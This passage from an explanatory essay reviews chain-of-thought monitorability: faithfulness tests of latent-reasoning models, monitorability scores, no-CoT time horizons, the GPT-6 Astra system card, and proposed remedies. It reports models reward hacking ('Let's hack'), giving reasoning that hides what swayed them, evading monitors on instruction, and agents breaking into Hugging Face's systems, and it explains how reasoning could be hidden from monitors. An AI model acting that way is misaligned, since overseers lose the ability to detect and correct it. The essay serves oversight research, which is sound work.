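With six thoughts on Llama-3.2-1B, the best version of SELR solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 30.8% for Coconut and 64.1% for written reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model whose thoughts represent a summary of the question, a description of the image and the reasoning. Its explanations were closer to the reference texts than Heima's on most measures.

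To check whether the explanations were faithful, they asked GPT-4o to score from 0 to 1 how well each one agreed with the model's answer. The best version averaged 0.53 when the answer was right and 0.24 when it was wrong. They take this gap as a sign that the explanations reflect real reasoning. But SELR learns to write reference solutions, which lead to right answers, so a good imitation of those solutions would agree with the model's answer when it was right and disagree when it was wrong, however the model had reached it.

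Suppose a model solved the car problem by averaging the two speeds correctly, but every explanation it was trained on set up an equation in d. If its latent thoughts contained little information about the method, its explanation would probably set up the equation too. The explanation would be fluent and mathematically correct, but it would describe a calculation the model hadn't done.

### Checking an explanation with a twin problem

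Swapping in the twin's thoughts can expose such an explanation, as long as researchers look at both the explanation and the answer:

| Driving time in the explanation | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 240 km | The explanation describes a value the model used |
| 7 hours | 120 km | The value is readable, but the model didn't use it |
| 3.5 hours, or none | 240 km | The model used the thoughts, but the explanation missed it |

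Ouali and colleagues did this with FLaRe, their latent diffusion model, and three other latent models. After the swap, FLaRe's decoded thoughts showed the twin's values in 81% of cases, compared with 25% to 45% for the other models. The decoded thoughts and the answer both followed the twin in about 41% of cases for FLaRe and 6% to 16% for the others. So when FLaRe's decoded thoughts showed the twin's values, its answer also followed the twin only about half the time.

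Coconut's thoughts showed the twin's values in 45% of cases, but its answer followed the twin in only 9%. When CODI's answer followed the twin, the reading showed this only about 40% of the time, compared with over 90% for FLaRe. A monitor that relied on these readings would therefore have raised false alarms about Coconut and missed causes of CODI's answers.

### Written reasoning can mislead too

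In the swap experiments, written reasoning usually had a strong effect on the answer. Swapping it changed more than half of the answers in each of Zhang and colleagues' models and 95% in Chang and colleagues' test. Developers can also edit written reasoning, for example by changing "3.5" to "7" and checking whether the model answers 240. To do the same with a latent thought, they first have to find the value in the vector.

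But text that affects the answer can leave out why the model wrote it. Suppose the car problem comes with a note that another student got 137 km. The model's written reasoning might skip subtracting the rest, arrive at 137 and never mention the note. Researchers can test for this by changing the number in the note or removing it. If the answer changes with the note but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is unfaithful. Aswal and colleagues cite studies in which written explanations misrepresented a model's reasons, and others in which apparent moments of insight or self-checking had little effect on the answer.

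Written reasoning can be incomplete, so developers also try to read the internal activity of models that reason in words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools on its models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

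## Judging what is lost for monitoring

A reader of a model's written solution to the car problem can see whether the model subtracted the 30-minute rest. If the model reasons in latent thoughts instead, the reader has only the answer and whatever interpretability tools can recover, and those tools can miss values the model used. How much oversight is lost depends on what the text used to reveal and what observers can still learn from the model's actions.

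### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring models' written reasoning. The position paper has about 40 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. It describes written reasoning as a transformer's working memory, because a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text.

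A monitor, usually another language model, can read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious passages. On hard tasks the model has to write its steps down, and on easier ones it often does so anyway. Korbak and colleagues call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud. They consider the propensity less robust, because it could weaken with new training or if the model discovers that someone is reading.

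The text can also be explicit. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly train a model to make its steps look good. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in how training scored them.

This argument has gaps, which its proponents acknowledge. A model could write down the harmless part of a plan and keep the incriminating part in its hidden states. Some harmful acts need little reasoning. And nothing guarantees that people will understand the text, although models that learned from human writing tend to use words as people do.

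The position paper lists several developments that could end this arrangement. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding or punishing the reasoning directly could teach models to write whatever earns reward, and rewards on final answers could have a similar but weaker effect. Finally, Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut and Huginn and warn that models with new latent reasoning architectures might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They ask developers to consider whether to go ahead with such a design and, if they release the model, to explain the decision in its system card, the safety document that companies publish with a new model.

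### A score for monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. The text the monitor reads doesn't have to reflect everything the model computed, as long as it contains enough for the prediction. Monitorability also depends on the monitor, since one that can't read French can't use an honest chain of thought written in French.

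Their score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0.

A more common measure, the F1 score, changes with how often a model misbehaves, which makes it hard to compare models. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest runs has an F1 score of 0.99 if half the runs contain cheating. If only one run in 100 does, the monitor raises as many false alarms as correct ones, and its F1 score drops to 0.66. The product of the two rates is 0.98 in both cases.

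The researchers need to know the truth about each run before they can score the monitor, and they use three kinds of test to get it:

- Intervention tests change the input and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, the car problem might come with a note that another student got 137 km.
- Process tests use problems with only a few routes to the right answer, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and ask whether the monitor can find the route in the text.
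- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something the researchers can check separately. If a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes every test, the model must have cheated.

Guan and colleagues compared monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or everything. At every level of reasoning effort, the chain-of-thought monitor did much better than the one given only actions and final answers. The monitor given everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI was then using.

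The actions-only score is a suggested baseline for how well monitoring would still work if models reasoned in neuralese. The gap between that score and the score when the monitor sees everything is a rough estimate of how much monitoring ability overseers would lose with a fully latent model. The estimate is rough because a latent model might also act differently, and monitors might learn to read some of its hidden states.

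Developers can also make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, but it takes more computation to run. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a monitorability tax.

### How much a model can do without writing

If monitoring is dependable because models need to write out their reasoning, developers need to know which tasks still require written steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026), a project of Redwood Research and several partners, measured this for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Its 43 sets of tasks covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and output restrictions kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

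The team estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some of these times came from measurements and small trials, and the language model Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate, which in simple form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the no-CoT time horizon. At t = h the success rate is 50%. If h is 3 minutes and b is 1, the model solves 75% of one-minute tasks and 20% of 12-minute tasks.

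GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Extending the trend gave about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. A second measure replaces human times with the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve each question in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time was 437 days.

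Three minutes may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. Ward and colleagues doubt that it's enough for complex long-term scheming. They also stress that they measured how much reasoning models could leave unwritten, which may differ from how much they do. The figure is a lower bound on ability, since better prompts might bring out more. But it may overstate how much models reason, because some questions tested recall and could be answered from memory.

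### What makes written steps less necessary

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studied what causes these changes by tracking two proxies for monitorability through development. One is the ability to solve tasks without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase. Controllability worries safety researchers because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it to mislead.

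Models that predicted text better after pretraining also reasoned better without writing, and some architectural changes improved this reasoning too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The effect of pretraining makes sense because much human writing leaves out steps. A model that has to predict "120" in "the trip took 4 hours with the rest, so B is 120 km away" does better if it can do the calculation within one pass. In December, draganover (*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2026) collected further evidence that the two go together and asked every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI had done. Companies can hardly avoid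 this cause of the decline, because the aim of pretraining is to predict text better.

However, looping could make prediction scores a poor guide. A model with recurrent depth might reason better without writing out its reasoning than its prediction score suggests, as Saunshi and colleagues' looped models did.

The finding on reinforcement learning differs from earlier results. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

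### GPT-6 Astra

*The Information* reported on Astra at the start of September 2026, just before the model's release. It cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development, who said that recurrent depth had improved the model's performance but that models using it would reveal less of their thinking. On 2 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Red Alert* that the techniques OpenAI was exploring might make monitoring difficult or impossible.

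Pachocki replied within hours that all of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. He wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models nobody can monitor. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

The next day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company used Guan and colleagues' tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and compared the two models at different lengths of reasoning:

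| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more. It remained in two tests, including one on health questions where a patient's opinion could sway the answer. The opinion changed how often Astra gave certain answers, but its reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently. Its final answers did mention the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than its predecessor.

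The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model before release, and the system card summarises its results. On competition mathematics, AISI put Astra's no-CoT horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling every 373 days, an increase that large would take more than three years. Astra also followed instructions about its chain of thought in 93% of cases, up from 48%. AISI could generally still understand Astra's reasoning, though it was more compressed and had more unclear phrases.

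AISI warned that contamination might have made the horizon too high. If some of the problems or close copies of them were in Astra's training data, the model could have memorized answers that a person would need half an hour to work out. AISI also had little time, did not test Astra as an agent, and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

### A second estimate of the horizon

A few days after the release, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results on 37 of the task sets from Ward and colleagues' project. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so there were too few hard tasks to show where its success rate falls to half. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the analysts deal with this:

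| Tasks included (short answers only) | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 real sets | 2.5 hours |
| The same sets plus ten imaginary ones, lasting 2 to 96 hours, with a score of zero | 19 minutes |
| Real sets without those that show no variation in success | 9 minutes |

The analysts themselves judge that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Inventing tasks that a model fails is an odd way to measure it, but they argue that Astra would surely fail some tasks of that length because it does so badly on certain short puzzles. The earlier figure for GPT-5.5 was also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. A horizon of half an hour also doesn't mean that Astra can reliably complete half-hour tasks, since the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only about a minute and a half with the imaginary tasks included.

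The raw scores, in per cent, are easier to trust than the horizons:

| Task, without a chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| A-level exam questions, multiple choice | 81 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

The two models had different prompts, which may have helped Astra a little. Memorised maths problems can't explain the gains on look-ups and visual puzzles, so contamination is unlikely to account for the whole jump. Adding meaningless filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 500, raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by another 12 points. Older commercial models got no benefit from filler in the tests that Pfau and colleagues cited.

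### What is known about Astra's architecture

OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, and much of the argument rests on inference.

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It runs some of its layers more than once | *The Information*'s reporting |
| OpenAI limits the looping to keep the reasoning readable | *The Information*'s reporting |
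| It uses three or four loops | An outside guess based on Pachocki's statement |
| It could already run with many more loops | Speculation |

The system card mentions architectural changes only to say that OpenAI is "quite confident" they don't explain the rise in controllability. In December, draganover was still describing Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

Pachocki's statement leaves open how Astra's depth compares with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It compares all of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, with GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI never published. The statement would hold if Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. It would also hold if Astra and Sol were equally deep. Pachocki also did not say whether the figure counts only the path through a single token, which matters if loops share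 stored states.

### Whether looping is to blame

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to any step toward latent reasoning. Both helped write the 2025 position paper, as did Pachocki. Before the system card appeared, Greenblatt wrote that Astra's reported design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the looping seemed limited, and worried mainly about what would happen if companies kept adding more until models reasoned almost entirely in latent space. After Pachocki's reply, Kokotajlo welcomed the low depth but still saw the start of a race to the bottom, because other companies might not stop where OpenAI had.

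Greenblatt's case draws on his experience helping to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and he argues that latent reasoning would have left them with far less evidence.

The best reason to worry about a small amount of looping is that it's easy to increase. A deeper ordinary model costs more to pretrain, while a looped one can sometimes run with more loops than it was trained with, as the converted TinyLlama did. But Ouro got worse with extra loops, and Huginn's gains levelled off. Results from the published models therefore don't suggest that companies would benefit from hundreds of loops, although OpenAI may have a better design. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo's fear is about future models, and the decline in Astra's monitorability neither confirms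 nor refutes it.

OpenAI explains that decline by rising capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons why the company can rely less on chains of thought:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and changing it.
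- Better pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

The evidence supports much of this. No-CoT horizons were already doubling every year in models that, as far as anyone knows, had no loops. OpenAI's November study links better pretraining to reasoning that needs no text. The system card attributes most of the lost monitorability to shorter chains of thought, as we would expect from a model that needs fewer written steps.

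But Astra's jump is far larger than the trend, and looping could have contributed to the decline by letting the model do more before each token. The system card rules out architecture only as an explanation for controllability. It also reports that controllability rose together with no-CoT ability, and the November study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT ability.

A small increase in depth could lengthen the no-CoT horizon considerably. Experiments on open-weight models, from the same project as Ward and colleagues' estimates, suggested that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon, although the researchers have little confidence in the exact figure because of several confounding factors. At that rate, doubling the depth would make the horizon about six times as long, which is most of the 8.6-fold increase that AISI measured. But repeating the same layers may help less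 than adding new ones, and Astra may be no deeper than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are also inconclusive. Large gains on chains of look-ups and small gains on exam questions fit the view that loops help a model combine facts but not store them. However, sudoku also requires combining many steps, and Astra barely improved at it.

OpenAI could test its explanation by training two versions of a smaller model, one with loops and one without, until they predict text equally well, and then comparing their no-CoT horizons. If the horizons were the same, the explanation would be much stronger. That result would also be bad for monitoring, because a company can remove loops from its next model but won't choose to make it less capable.

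Some people doubt that written reasoning could have lasted as a safeguard. They argue that monitoring works because models can't do much without writing, so it must weaken as models improve, whether or not they use loops. The text was never a full record of the computation, and a readable chain of thought can give overseers false confidence. When Astra answered the health questions, for example, its reasoning looked sound but left out what had swayed it. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that a firm promise to protect chains of thought could get in the way of better methods, such as training that makes the reasoning itself safer.

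The forecast behind this view has held up well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reported on 2 December that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. But a temporary safeguard can still be worth keeping while it works. In Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors that could read the reasoning caught far more than those that saw only actions, and Astra's monitorability mostly recovered when it wrote at length. Many agents also work on tasks that take people hours or days, well beyond any estimate of Astra's horizon that includes harder tasks. That is only partly reassuring, because a long task contains many short decisions, and a model could make some of them without writing anything.

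### Limits on depth

The most direct remedy is to cap opaque serial depth. Developers can check a cap before training, without relying on how the model behaves in tests. Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to help set up an industry standard with careful technical specifications. Winter (2026) argues more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it.

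A useful cap would have to limit loops per answer as well as per token, and cover the maximum a model can run as well as the number it normally uses. Even then, it would stop only one cause of the decline. If better pretraining is responsible for most of Astra's gain, a model could stay under the cap and still need fewer written steps every year.

Companies could instead commit to a minimum level of measured monitorability, whatever the architecture. OpenAI has moved in this direction by writing that it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it or whether a later model has crossed it.

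### Disclosure

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards, and OpenAI did so for Astra even though the results were unflattering. Under an EU code of practice, developers file such results with the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). Ward and colleagues want companies to track no-CoT horizons as well, because the tests take few resources to run.

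To settle the dispute over Astra, OpenAI would need to publish how many loops the model runs in training and in use, how the loops share stored states, and how the model's depth compares with GPT-5.6 Sol's. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private, but an independent auditor could check them and publish only the resulting depth. Pachocki favours safety requirements that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

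Outside monitors also need reasoning they can read. OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought from users, partly to avoid pressure to make it look good, and provides summaries instead. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

### Training for monitorability

Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. The obvious way is to reward a model when a monitor reads it correctly, but the model might then learn to write whatever satisfies that monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method from an October 2026 paper that needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples of misbehaviour. It rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, as measured by mutual information:

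I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the chain of thought, Y is the output, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a model answers the car problem with 120 km half the time and 137 km the other half. Before we read its reasoning, our uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the reasoning always shows whether the model subtracted the rest time, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the chain of thought is always empty, the mutual information is zero.

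The team tested the method on three models that had become less monitorable: one through compression of its reasoning, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not become less monitorable, monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses from the chain of thought, and the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer.

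These results are encouraging, but mutual information alone can't show whether a chain of thought explains the answer or only states it. A chain of thought containing only "I will answer 137" would fully predict the output but wouldn't help anyone find the mistake if 137 were wrong. The method also puts training pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI has tried to avoid since its first reasoning model, although the pressure doesn't come from a judge that the model could learn to satisfy.

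A model trained this way could still solve the same problems without writing. The training strengthens its propensity to think out loud, which Korbak and colleagues consider less robust than a need to do so. This training could help with a looped model that still writes a chain of thought, but a model that reasons only in continuous thoughts has no text to improve. For that case, Pachocki suggests training monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity and combining them with monitors that read its text.
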